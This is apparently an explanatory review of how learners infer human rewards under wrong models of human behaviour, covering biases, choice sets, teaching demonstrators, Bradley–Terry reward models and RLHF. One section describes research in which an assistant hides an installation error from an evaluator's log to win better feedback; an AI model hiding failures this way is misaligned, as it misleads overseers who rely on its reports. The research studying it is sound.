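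A simplified calculation, which ignores the holes and the delay and sets the top reward at 4 and the bottom one at 1, shows how large the error can get. The learner starts with equal belief in all 25 combinations of whole-number values, which gives a log loss of 3.2. Under its model with β = 10, someone with the true reward would choose the bottom about once in ten trillion times. After one choice of the bottom, the log loss is 32.5. With β = 1 it is 5.6, which is still worse than the prior. The improvement fits Ghosal and colleagues' finding that a lower β helps with short-sighted people. But the person will make the same choice next time, so further observations strengthen the false conclusion.

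Log loss has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can make a learner's average loss worse than the prior's even if it does well with most people. Log loss also doesn't measure how well the learner would act on its beliefs, because a learner can give the true reward a tiny probability and still pick the right action. In this example, though, the learner would act badly and collect 1 when it could have collected 4.

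### Roughly the right bias

Chan and colleagues also tested a learner that was given the kind of bias but not its strength. In many cases it did much better than the learner that assumed Boltzmann noise. Inference was still significantly better than under the Boltzmann model when the learner assumed the wrong form of bias, treating a person who looked a fixed number of steps ahead as one who discounted steeply, or the reverse.

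The ice grid suggests why. If the person looks four steps ahead but the learner assumes three, the learner still treats the top reward as out of the person's sight, so it keeps its prior about that reward.

Chan and colleagues' result is much more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorem that no error in the discount rate is small enough to be safe. The two differ because Chan and colleagues' learner had to choose among a few dozen modest rewards. Their result also describes the average person in a set of problems, and some of the mismatches they tried led to worse inferences than others.

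### Biased people can reveal more

If the learner knows the bias exactly, a biased person can be more informative than a rational one. After 30 steps on the random problems, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the learner's log loss was lower than with a rational person. Strong optimism gave the lowest loss, followed by a setting of the illusion-of-control formula that reverses the illusion, so that the person sees each action's outcome as almost a coin toss. Chan and colleagues chose the best setting of each bias for this comparison after seeing the results. Many other settings made inference harder, especially the extreme ones.

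A rational person's behavior often reveals little about their reward because they would do the same thing under many different rewards. On the ice grid, a rational person goes round a hole to reach a reward of 4 whether the nearer reward is worth 0 or 1. A person who looks only five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward if it is worth 1, so their route reveals its value. Giles and Chan's beginner, who presses a button again after getting an apple, is informative for a similar reason.

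Chan and colleagues prove that an irrational person's policy can fully reveal the reward even when a rational person's reveals nothing about it. Suppose one action earns θ, a whole number from 1 to N, and the other earns nothing. A rational person always takes the first, whatever θ is. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes the second with probability 1/(1 + e^θ), which is different for every θ, so a learner that knows the person's exact policy can work out θ. Learning θ from observed choices might require a very long record, though, because the person takes the worse action only about 1.2 times in 10,000 if θ is 9 and about 0.5 times in 10,000 if θ is 10.

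In the driving simulation, a car had to merge into a lane with two slower cars while trying to keep up its speed. The learner inferred which of four weights the driver put on speed. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the learner's log loss was 1.383, almost the same as the 1.386 it would score with no data, because the driver merged between the two cars whatever the weight. The log loss fell to 0.824 with five steps and 0.690 with three, because a driver who planned less far ahead went off the road to overtake if the weight on speed was high enough. These two losses are almost exactly what the learner would score if one of the four weights led the driver off the road with five steps and two did with three.

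The extra information therefore came entirely from very bad driving. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to demonstrate with a bias on purpose. For driving, this would be easier in a simulator than on a road. They also accept that a learner needs a precise model of the bias to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

### Options the person never considered

A person can also choose sensibly while considering only some of the available options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy wrapping because they didn't notice a cheaper, dull-looking pack with more peanuts. A learner that assumes the shopper compared the two packs will infer a preference for flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

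A person's choice set is the set of options they actually consider. Freedman and colleagues sort a learner's mistakes about it into five classes, according to how the assumed choice set differs from the real one and whether the real one includes the option that is best for the person. They leave out cases in which the person picks an option outside the assumed set, because the learner would detect the mistake and could fall back on some safe behaviour.

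| Class | The learner's list | Did the person consider the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Omits some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options the person didn't consider | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Omits some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options the person didn't consider | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Omits some and adds others | No | 2.059 |

The regret figures come from four 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava and a goal worth 2 in the far corner. The learner knew the goal's value but not how the person valued lava or long walks. For each class, Freedman and colleagues drew six random pairs of lists of paths on each grid. The simulated person picked the best path on one list, and the learner interpreted the choice as if it had been made from the other. Regret is the true reward lost compared with a learner that knew the person's list. It can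 be negative because a false assumption sometimes happens to make the learner's estimate more accurate.

The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong list usually didn't change the machine's route enough to matter. Learners with lists that were too short (A1) tended to be overconfident, and those with lists that were too long (A2) tended to be underconfident. One possible reason for this seemingly backwards result is that many of the extra paths closely resembled the chosen one, and choosing an option is weaker evidence when the list contains near-copies of it.

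The averages for the A classes are near zero because opposite mistakes about the person's list of options cancel. Suppose the person would choose the same option from list X as from list Y, and let R(X) be the true reward the learner earns if it sees that choice and assumes list X. If the person's list is X and the learner assumes Y, the regret is R(X) − R(Y). In the reverse case, it is R(Y) − R(X). When the two mistakes are equally likely, the expected regret is exactly zero. The same-choice condition holds in the A classes because the person always picks the best option. Swapping the lists turns an A1 case into an A2 case and an A3 case into another A3 case.

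Real mistakes are unlikely to be so evenly balanced. People often overlook options, but a learner that lists every possible route will seldom leave out one the person thought of. The theorem doesn't cover a learner whose list is always too long. Class A2 did no detectable harm in the experiment, but the person in that experiment had always considered the best option.

### Concluding the opposite of the truth

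Class B3 had by far the highest average regret, although high regret was rare. One of its 24 runs had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for half of that average.

Freedman and colleagues trace the worst inference errors to cases where the person's choice looks to the learner like the worst one available. In their example, the person dislikes both lava and long walks but considers only two bad paths, and takes the one with slightly less lava. If the learner's list contains both of those and some shorter paths (B2), it correctly infers that the person dislikes lava but wrongly infers that they like long walks. If its list leaves out the path that the person rejected (B3), the chosen path is the longest on the list and has the most lava, so the learner infers that the person wants as much as possible of both.

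They write that only B3 can produce a complete reversal. That is true if the person considered at least two options, because a B2 list always includes the options they rejected. But the peanut shopper considered only one pack, so this is a B2 case, and the learner still infers the complete reverse of the shopper's preferences.

A fifth grid tested a bias that people might have. The word "goal" suggests the place where a journey ends, so the simulated person considered only paths that end there. The learner treated the goal as one feature of the grid among others. The best path avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal, so the simulated person never considered it and took a long path through lava instead. The learner's inferences were badly wrong, with a regret of 0.666, about three times the average for B2.

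Freedman and colleagues suggest that a learner should err towards assuming a long list, which makes the rare but disastrous B3 less likely. But this advice doesn't help in the peanut example or the fifth grid, two of the most believable cases in their paper, because the learner's list was already too long in both. They acknowledge that random lists aren't a realistic model of what people overlook.

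Insurance records suggest that real people do choose from short lists. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, studied households' choices of car insurance deductible, the part of each claim that the household pays itself. Earlier studies of this kind had often implied an implausibly strong aversion to risk. Barseghyan and colleagues assumed only that every household considered some minimum number of the deductibles on offer. Low risk aversion could then explain the choices, and at least a quarter of households were practically indifferent to risk. But this explanation requires that more than three in four households considered only some of the deductibles.

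Their method assumes a minimum number of options that each household considered, without guessing which ones it overlooked. If a household considered at least two of three deductibles, the one it chose can't be its least favourite. This gives a range of possible preferences, which contains the true ones if the assumed minimum is right and the rest of the model holds. If a household considered only one option, its choice reveals nothing about its preferences. The results show that considering only a few options could explain these choices, but nobody knows how much risk the households wanted to take.

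### People who are trying to teach

People who know that a machine is learning from them may act differently to make their wishes clear. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call such people pedagogic, and they call people who simply pursue the reward literal. A learner can mistake either kind of person for the other, and one of these mistakes is worse than the other.

Suppose a robot knows that it may use the pavement and wants to find out whether it may also cross the grass. If the grass is fine, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, but a teacher always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is off limits, both keep to the pavement. The robot initially considers the two possibilities equally likely, then sees somebody on the pavement. If it assumes that the person is literal, the probability that the grass is off limits rises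 to two thirds. If it assumes that they are teaching, the probability rises to one. A robot that assumes teaching when the person is literal and the grass is fine will therefore become certain of the wrong answer half the time. A robot that mistakes a teacher for a literal person will at worst be less sure than it could have been.

Milli and Dragan prove that this ranking never reverses. Let U be a payoff that the person and the learner share, such as the accuracy of the inferred reward. H₀ is a literal person and R₀ is the learner that does best with H₀. H₁ is a teacher, who does at least as well with R₀ as a literal person would, and R₁ is the learner that does best with H₁. Then

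U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The outer two inequalities hold because each learner is the best one for its own kind of person, and the middle one follows from the definition of a teacher. Mistaking a literal person for a teacher is the last pairing, so it can't do better than the second, mistaking a teacher for a literal person. Milli and Dragan say it is always worse, as does *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), but the inequalities allow ties. The proof assumes that the teaching helps a literal learner, so it wouldn't cover hints that only a learner expecting them could benefit from.

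They checked the result on demonstrations from 60 people recruited online. Each participant crossed a grid to a goal worth ten points. Tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the participant two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants played only for their own points. Others knew that another person would learn from their demonstration and that they would also earn the points that person scored.

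As the theorem predicts, the learner that assumed teaching did significantly worse with literal people than the literal learner did with teachers. Surprisingly, the literal learner also did slightly better with the people who were trying to teach, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. This was partly because many of them didn't teach the way the model assumes. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of them, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the literal group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with 70% teachers, the accuracy of the learner that assumed teaching fell by about ten points to 90%, and the literal learner's hardly changed. At 90%, the learner that assumed teaching would still have beaten the literal learner, so people must also have departed from the model in some other way.

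A half-and-half mixture of the two models predicted the teaching group much better than either model alone, but using it didn't improve the learner's inferences. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can predict behaviour better yet be worse for inferring what people want. Their example can be restated with commuters. Of three commuters in a hurry, two run to the station and one walks. Of six who are not in a hurry, two walk and four stroll. Model 1 matches these proportions. Model 2 differs only in its incorrect assumption that two thirds of the unhurried commuters walk. Model 1 therefore gives the nine observations four times the probability that Model 2 does.

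Now the learner has to say who was in a hurry, and it starts by assuming that the two groups are equally large. It identifies the runners and the strollers correctly under either model. For the three walkers, Model 1 gives even odds, and Model 2 gives two to one that they weren't in a hurry, which is right for two of the three. Model 2 therefore gives the correct set of answers a probability of 14.8%, against 12.5% for Model 1. (The paper prints one factor of two thirds too many, which would reverse the result.)

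Model 2 does better here only because its error offsets the learner's false assumption about group sizes. But the same thing can happen without such an assumption, as with the commuter who often overlooked the middle of three trains.

### Overlooked or rejected?

In the most damaging of these cases, the learner treats an option the person never considered as one they rejected. The short-sighted person on the ice overlooked the reward at the top of the grid, the shopper overlooked the cheaper peanuts, and the literal person on the pavement didn't think to signal anything about the grass. Random errors would vary in direction from day to day, but an oversight usually produces the same false evidence every time.

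The milder mistakes mostly lead the learner to infer too little. A literal learner watching a teacher stays less certain than it could be, as does one that assumes too low a β. A learner that assumes a horizon that is slightly too short keeps its prior about distant rewards.

This seems to argue for assuming that people consider very few options, while Freedman and colleagues recommend assuming that they consider many. The two recommendations guard against different errors. The learner in the lava example inferred the opposite of the truth because its list of options was missing a bad path that the person had considered and rejected. A good list includes the bad options that the person rejected and leaves out the good ones that they missed. A learner that can't tell which options the person considered could follow Barseghyan and colleagues and keep every reward that would explain the person's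 choices under some plausible list. Its conclusions would be vaguer, but it would be much less likely to be certain of the opposite of the truth.

### Why nobody can check the answer

Nearly all the people in these experiments are simulated. Chan and colleagues give two reasons. Researchers can't assign a bias to a real person, who will have a mixture of biases, including some that nobody has described. They also don't know the person's true reward, so they can't check the inferred reward against it. They could ask people what they want, but turning the answers into a reward function requires a second human model, of how people report their wants. If both models omit the same bias, the two rewards will match and both will be wrong.

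The usual solution is to give people a reward to pursue. Milli and Dragan paid participants two cents a point, and Hong and colleagues had players aim for a landing pad. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to run a delivery van that made $50 by reaching its destination and lost $50 by hitting a sheep, then asked which of two short drives they preferred. After excluding people who scored poorly on a test of their understanding of the task or who preferred to hit a sheep, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

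Assigning participants a reward gives researchers a true reward to check against, but filtering out careless and confused people removes behavior that a noise model is supposed to describe. An assigned reward also can't reproduce the biases that come with a person's own desires, because people don't crave a simulated delivery the way a smoker craves a cigarette. Methods that learn the human model from examples, such as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), also need known rewards for their training data, so they have the same problem.

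Sport is a partial exception, since professional players clearly want to win. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of this field and its older counterpart in economics, cites research by Axel Anderson and colleagues that traces tennis professionals' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. In most other settings, people's goals are not so clear. Rawat and Rust report that there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who can't optimise perfectly, or on telling whether a poor choice comes from limited ability or from a false belief.

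## Do reward models trained on human comparisons share the problem?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators usually pick the better of two answers to a prompt. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, typically a neural network that gives each answer a score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The fitting usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, the Boltzmann formula for two options:

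P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j)))).

The scale of the scores r absorbs β.

Reward models trained on human comparisons avoid some of the earlier problems. An annotator who compares complete answers to a single prompt has nothing to plan for, so a misjudged discount rate can't distort the scores. If annotators pick the better of two answers more often than the worse one, enough comparisons of that pair will reveal which is better. But each answer gets only one score, which has to be consistent with the scores of all the others, so errors in the gaps between scores still matter.

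Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that the random errors behind the formula could be fixed biases that differ between annotators, so that all the randomness comes from which annotator gets the question. This explanation doesn't fit the annotators in Ghafouri and colleagues' data who contradicted themselves, but Sun and colleagues note that randomness within each judgement can produce the same formula.

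### Right order, wrong gaps

Suppose answers A, B and C are again worth 4, 2.2 and 0. Annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model nine times in ten and pick at random the rest of the time. They prefer A to B 82.2% of the time, B to C 86.0% and A to C 93.4%, so the majority is right about every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these percentages imply score gaps of 1.53, 1.82 and 2.65. The first two gaps add to 3.35, not 2.65, so no three scores can reproduce all three percentages, and the fitted reward depends on which pairs the annotators compared.

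| Pairs compared | A | B | C | How far B lies from C to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 3.35 | 1.82 | 0 | 54% |
| A–B and A–C | 2.65 | 1.11 | 0 | 42% |
| B–C and A–C | 2.65 | 1.82 | 0 | 69% |
| All three, equally often | 3.05 | 1.65 | 0 | 54% |
| True values | 4 | 2.2 | 0 | 55% |

The annotators behave identically in every row. Yet the scores in the second row wrongly put a coin toss between A and C above B, and those in the third wrongly put B above a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C.

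With more answers, the reward model can even get the order wrong. Suppose four answers are worth 4, 3.8, 2 and 0, and annotators compare the first with the last, the second with the third, and the third with the last. The reward model places the first answer 2.65 above the last and the second 1.53 + 1.68 = 3.21 above the last, so it ranks the second answer highest. This happens because random picks shrink one large gap more than they shrink two smaller ones.

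Real datasets are sparse enough for this to happen. Sun and colleagues point out that each answer typically appears in just one comparison. By contrast, 130 chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's comparisons, had each taken part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. A reward model has to infer the missing comparisons by treating similar answers alike.

### Is the right order enough?

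Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need to estimate accurately how much better one answer is than another. If a system samples several answers and returns the one with the highest score, it will return the same answer under any score that rises with the true value. They assume only that annotators become more accurate as the true difference in value between two answers grows, which allows for occasional random picks and normally distributed errors.

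This argument holds for picking the best of several samples, but chatbot training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal policy then multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With λ = 1, the true gap between A and B multiplies the odds of A over B by 6, while the gap in the third row of the table multiplies them by only 2.3. Lowering λ could correct the odds for that pair, but it would make the odds of B over C too high.

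Sun and colleagues also prove a guarantee about the learned order, which holds only if the reward model agrees with more than 85% of the annotators' labels. In their worked example, annotators label between 67% and 84% of pairs correctly, depending on their skill and on how much the answers differ. Even a perfect reward model would agree only with the correct labels, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any of the four cases they calculate.

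Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove a more pessimistic result in *Mind the Gap*. For the kind of smooth functions that neural networks compute, a nearly perfect fit doesn't guarantee a good ranking. Their proof uses two nearly identical answers, one of which everybody prefers. Every network in the class gives the two almost the same score, so a network that scores everything zero fits almost as well as any other. But it gets the pair wrong every time, because the proof counts a tie as choosing the worse answer. Confusing such similar answers often does little harm, but it can be dangerous when a single extra character changes a dose from 10 mg to 100 mg.

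One proposed remedy is to train for a minimum gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, with a larger minimum when the answers differ more in meaning. Language models trained with this method won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons. But the gaps then partly reflect differences in meaning, so they are a worse measure of how strongly people prefer one answer.

When the Bradley–Terry model is false, Mohri and Zhong's error bounds can contain an extra term that more data doesn't remove. This term is the lowest average loss that one set of scores can achieve, minus the loss from fitting each pair separately. In the example with answers A, B and C, with all pairs compared equally often, the term is only 0.0025, even though the fitted gap between A and C is 3.05 instead of 4.

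Guo (2026) claims in a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, that the number of comparisons needed jumps discontinuously under any misspecified preference model. This can't be true for every goal. A learner can find the better of two answers by counting votes, and the number of votes it needs changes smoothly as annotators depart from the logistic curve. A jump can easily occur when the goal is to estimate the gaps in reward to a fixed accuracy, because no amount of data is enough once misspecification causes an error larger than the allowed error.

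### Annotators who want different things

The examples so far assume annotators share the same values. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, let each person follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly but with their own values, which range from 0 to 1. An average of different logistic curves usually isn't logistic, so a single reward model is misspecified even though a separate one for each person would fit perfectly. They measure the harm as distortion, the highest average value any policy could give people divided by the average value they actually get.

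Suppose one person in five values answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining four value a at 0 and the other answers at 0.11 each. With β = 5, a wins 49.1% of its comparisons, so the reward model ranks it last, even though its average value is 0.2 and that of each other answer is 0.088. The comparisons understate the minority's preference, which is about nine times as strong as the majority's, because nobody can choose an answer more than 100% of the time.

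Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 for β = 5. For a method that fits a reward model and then picks the highest-scoring answer, they prove an upper limit equal to the square of this number, or 6.4.

The possible harm is much greater when the chatbot has to stay close to its starting model. Suppose 3% of people value answer b at 1 and answers a and c at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0. With β = 5, b beats c 3.6% of the time and a beats c only 3.2% of the time. If there is fewer than one comparison of a with b for every 110 of a with c and 110 of b with c, the fitted model scores b above a. Yet people would choose a over b 71% of the time, and a's average value is more than six times b's.

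This error is harmless if the chatbot can answer c. If the starting model almost never produces c and training can't move far from it, the chatbot must choose between a and b, and will choose b. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion in these cases can grow exponentially with β. Their construction requires the annotators to compare a very different mix of answers from the one the chatbot produces. They leave open how large the distortion can be when the two mixes match.

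An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy directly, without fitting a reward. The policy must win at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy the chatbot is allowed to adopt. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds the formula above, however the annotators' pairs are chosen. All these results are worst cases, and they assume that one person's 0.2 means the same as another's, which comparisons alone can't establish.

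### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Annotators also compare short clips of a robot or a game character. The standard model adds up the rewards within each clip and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the totals. In a task where every step gives a reward of −1, a clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both total −2, so the model predicts that annotators will prefer each clip half the time.

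Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge clips by how far the choices in them fall short of the best ones. They call this regret, though here it belongs to the clip and not to the learner. If every action has a certain outcome,

regret = V∗(start) − (rewards in the clip + V∗(end)),

where V∗ is the highest total reward obtainable from a state onwards. The clip that moves towards the goal has a regret of 0, and the one that moves away has a regret of 4.

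They tested both models on the 1,812 preferences from the delivery-van game described earlier. The average log loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made. The regret model described people better, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

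Both models produced near-optimal driving with large sets of comparisons, and the regret model did so more often with small sets. However, Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the summed-reward model's performance, and without that batch the model did worse than driving at random.

Under the summed-reward model, adding the same number to every step's reward doesn't change the predictions for clips of equal length. Comparisons of such clips therefore can't identify that number, which may determine whether finishing the task is worthwhile. For example, if each step earns +1 instead of −1, the best policy is never to reach the goal.

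Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked what happens if people judge by regret but the learner assumes summed reward. With perfect data, the learner can then recover

A∗(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s),

which is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for the others. It treats this quantity as the reward. Surprisingly, this does no harm, because the best policies stay the same. The earlier theorem on policy orderings implies something stronger. On average, A∗ differs from the true reward only by potential shaping with V∗ as the potential, so it ranks all policies correctly at the true discount rate.

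Using an estimate of A∗ as a reward can go wrong when the estimate has errors. In 1,080 runs on small gridworlds, Knox and colleagues compared a learner that did this with one that took the action with the highest estimated A∗ in each state. Their performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, which learner did better depended on whether some loop through the grid had a positive total score. If one did, the first learner could go round it forever, which was a good policy only when the true task also had no end. Adding dummy steps with a reward of 0 after the end of the task reduced this bias towards looping but didn't remove it.

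Developers trained ChatGPT and similar systems as if each reply were a separate task, even in a long conversation. If annotators judge only a reply's immediate reward, this approach ignores the reply's later effects. If they judge by regret, the score already includes those effects, and the approach makes sense. But adding up such scores over a whole conversation would bring back the undetermined constant, which would arbitrarily favour longer or shorter conversations.

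Another approach is to change how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments that trained people to follow a chosen preference model or changed the question they were asked.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An evaluator may not know everything an AI system did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) keep the Boltzmann formula but apply it to the total reward the evaluator expects, given what they saw. In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads only a log.

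Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and leaving the computer alone is worth 0. An evaluator who sees an error message in the log values it at −5. If the assistant hides the message, an evaluator who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values the empty log at −0.5. A learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything will infer that hiding the error is worth 4.5 points.

Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases where each state always looks the same to the evaluator. A policy's apparent value is

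true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

If training produces a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse, human evaluators must overestimate it more than the best policy or underestimate it less. The first case is called deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. For example, an assistant is overjustifying when it fills the log with unwanted detail to prove that it did the work.

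Telling the learner exactly what the evaluator believes helps, but may not be enough. If a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, the learner can infer from comparisons only the average value of those two outcomes, weighted by the evaluator's beliefs. It could give the outcome with suppressed messages an arbitrarily high reward and still fit all the feedback.

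In four simulated tests, standard training never found the best policy. A learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, but Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck because the feedback hadn't determined which policy was best.

When the feedback does determine the value of every possible outcome, they prove that a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. This result is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorem about mistaken transition probabilities, but the bound on the error grows with the size of the true values. If large rewards and penalties nearly cancel, an error that is small compared with them could still reverse a preference.

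### What accuracy on held-out comparisons protects

Developers often test a reward model by checking how many comparisons it orders correctly in data they kept out of training. A reward model can be highly accurate on this test and still have a serious error. Suppose one answer in a thousand is terrible but gets the highest score, and the reward model orders all the others perfectly. If the test pairs are random, about 99.8% don't include the terrible answer, so accuracy is at least that high. A chatbot trained without limit to maximise the score will give only the terrible answer. A system that picks the highest-scoring of 100 samples will return it about 10% of the time, and one that picks from 1,000 will return it 63% of the time.

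Limiting how far training can move the chatbot from its starting model gives some protection. Suppose the reward model's scores are wrong by e on average over the starting model's answers. If a new policy makes no answer more than k times as likely as before, the average error over its answers is at most ke. The policy that scores highest under this limit is then at most 2ke worse than the best policy the limit allows. Picking the best of ten samples makes no answer more than ten times as likely, so if e is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the answer with the highest score is on average at most 0.2 worse than the best of the ten. The guarantee is useful only if the scores' average error is small, and a reward model's accuracy at ordering pairs of answers doesn't measure that error.

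Accuracy is also a poor guide to how quickly training will work. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the chatbot is likely to produce. Their lower bound on training time is proportional to the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold. They also warn that a benchmark can be misleading if its prompts or answers differ from those used in training.

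Some errors do no harm, and a few help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that wrong scores for very unlikely answers barely affect training at first. However, guaranteeing this for longer training requires those answers to start out exponentially less likely. They also show that scoring a mediocre answer too low can speed up learning, because a chatbot that already gives that answer often might otherwise get stuck on it. Their measures, which weight ranking mistakes by likely harm, usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

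Held-out comparisons also contain the annotators' mistakes. If the evaluators who read only the log also label the test data, a reward model that favours hidden errors can get a perfect score.

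## Can a learner find out that its model of people is wrong?

A false human model can predict new behaviour perfectly, so checking predictions against fresh data isn't enough to expose it. One response is to learn the human model from behaviour together with the reward, instead of assuming it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A learner that attributes this to steep discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, when in fact the student underestimated how long the paper would take. If the learner could infer how the student plans, nobody would have to specify that bias in advance.

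### Many explanations of the same behaviour

Behaviour alone doesn't contain enough information for a learner to find out that its model of people is wrong, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The person's policy is π = p(R). For every reward function there is some planner that produces π, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return π. So even a learner that knows what the person would do in every situation can't rule out any reward function.

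That ignorance can lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy a machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible. If there are two options, each worth between −1 and 1, a machine that always picks the same one could get 2 points less than the other would have given. Choosing by coin toss limits the loss to 1 point on average, and no policy has a lower limit.

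One objection is that most of these planners are absurd and that a learner should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the reward. The table shows their constructions applied to a commuter who always takes the connecting train.

| Explanation | How the commuter plans | What the commuter wants |
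|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Looks for the best route, with some biases | Short journeys |
| Indifferent | Follows the observed policy whatever the reward | Nothing |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do whatever they actually do |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To avoid whatever they actually do |
| Reversed | Looks for the worst route, with the same biases | Long journeys |

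All five explanations predict the same behaviour. Any program that describes a planner and a reward can also generate the policy, by running the planner on the reward, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations add only a few lines to that description, so they are among the simplest possible.

The reversed explanation comes from defining a planner −p that treats any reward as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). If p maximises reward, −p minimises it. Then

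(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Adding two minus signs to the true explanation turns it into one with exactly the opposite reward and barely lengthens the program.

The small difference in complexity between the true explanation and its reverse depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, a single character could stand for the true explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but acknowledge that nobody has settled what a reasonable language is. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so even a ten-bit difference would mean odds of about 1,000 to 1 between the two. But those odds would come from how the language handles minus signs, and could favour either explanation.

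Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the true explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. They think so partly because human biases are intricate. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include such details. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, which suggests that behaviour doesn't determine which ones are. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed explanation remains a problem.

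None of this would matter to someone who only wanted to predict the commuter. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, notes that two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful for prediction. But a machine that acts on the inferred reward would book the commuter either the fastest train or the slowest, depending on which theory it used.

The missing information might lie in how people reach their decisions. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and believe from his confidence that his hand is even better. These two rewards are opposites. Someone who could inspect her reasoning could see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, but only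 if they knew which parts of her reasoning represented the cards and which represented his manner.

Otherwise, a learner needs assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about what someone else wants, so people must already share such assumptions.

### Learning how a person plans

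Shah and colleagues tested two such assumptions. Both of their algorithms represent the planner as a neural network structured like the Bellman updates described earlier, and assume that the person plans the same way on every task.

Algorithm 1 also assumes that the learner knows what the person wants on some tasks. It trains the network to predict behaviour on 7,000 of those tasks, then fixes the network and adjusts the rewards on 1,000 new tasks until the predictions match what the person did. Algorithm 2 is given no rewards, but assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 of the person's policies. Starting from an optimal planner helps the learner avoid the reversed explanation.

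The tasks were 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had rewards, some of them negative. The 12 simulated people were an optimal planner, two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and people over- or underconfident about where their moves would lead, each with and without Boltzmann noise. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a machine earned by planning perfectly for the inferred reward. The first two columns are averages calculated from Shah and colleagues' results for each kind of person.

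| Learner | People without noise | People with noise | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
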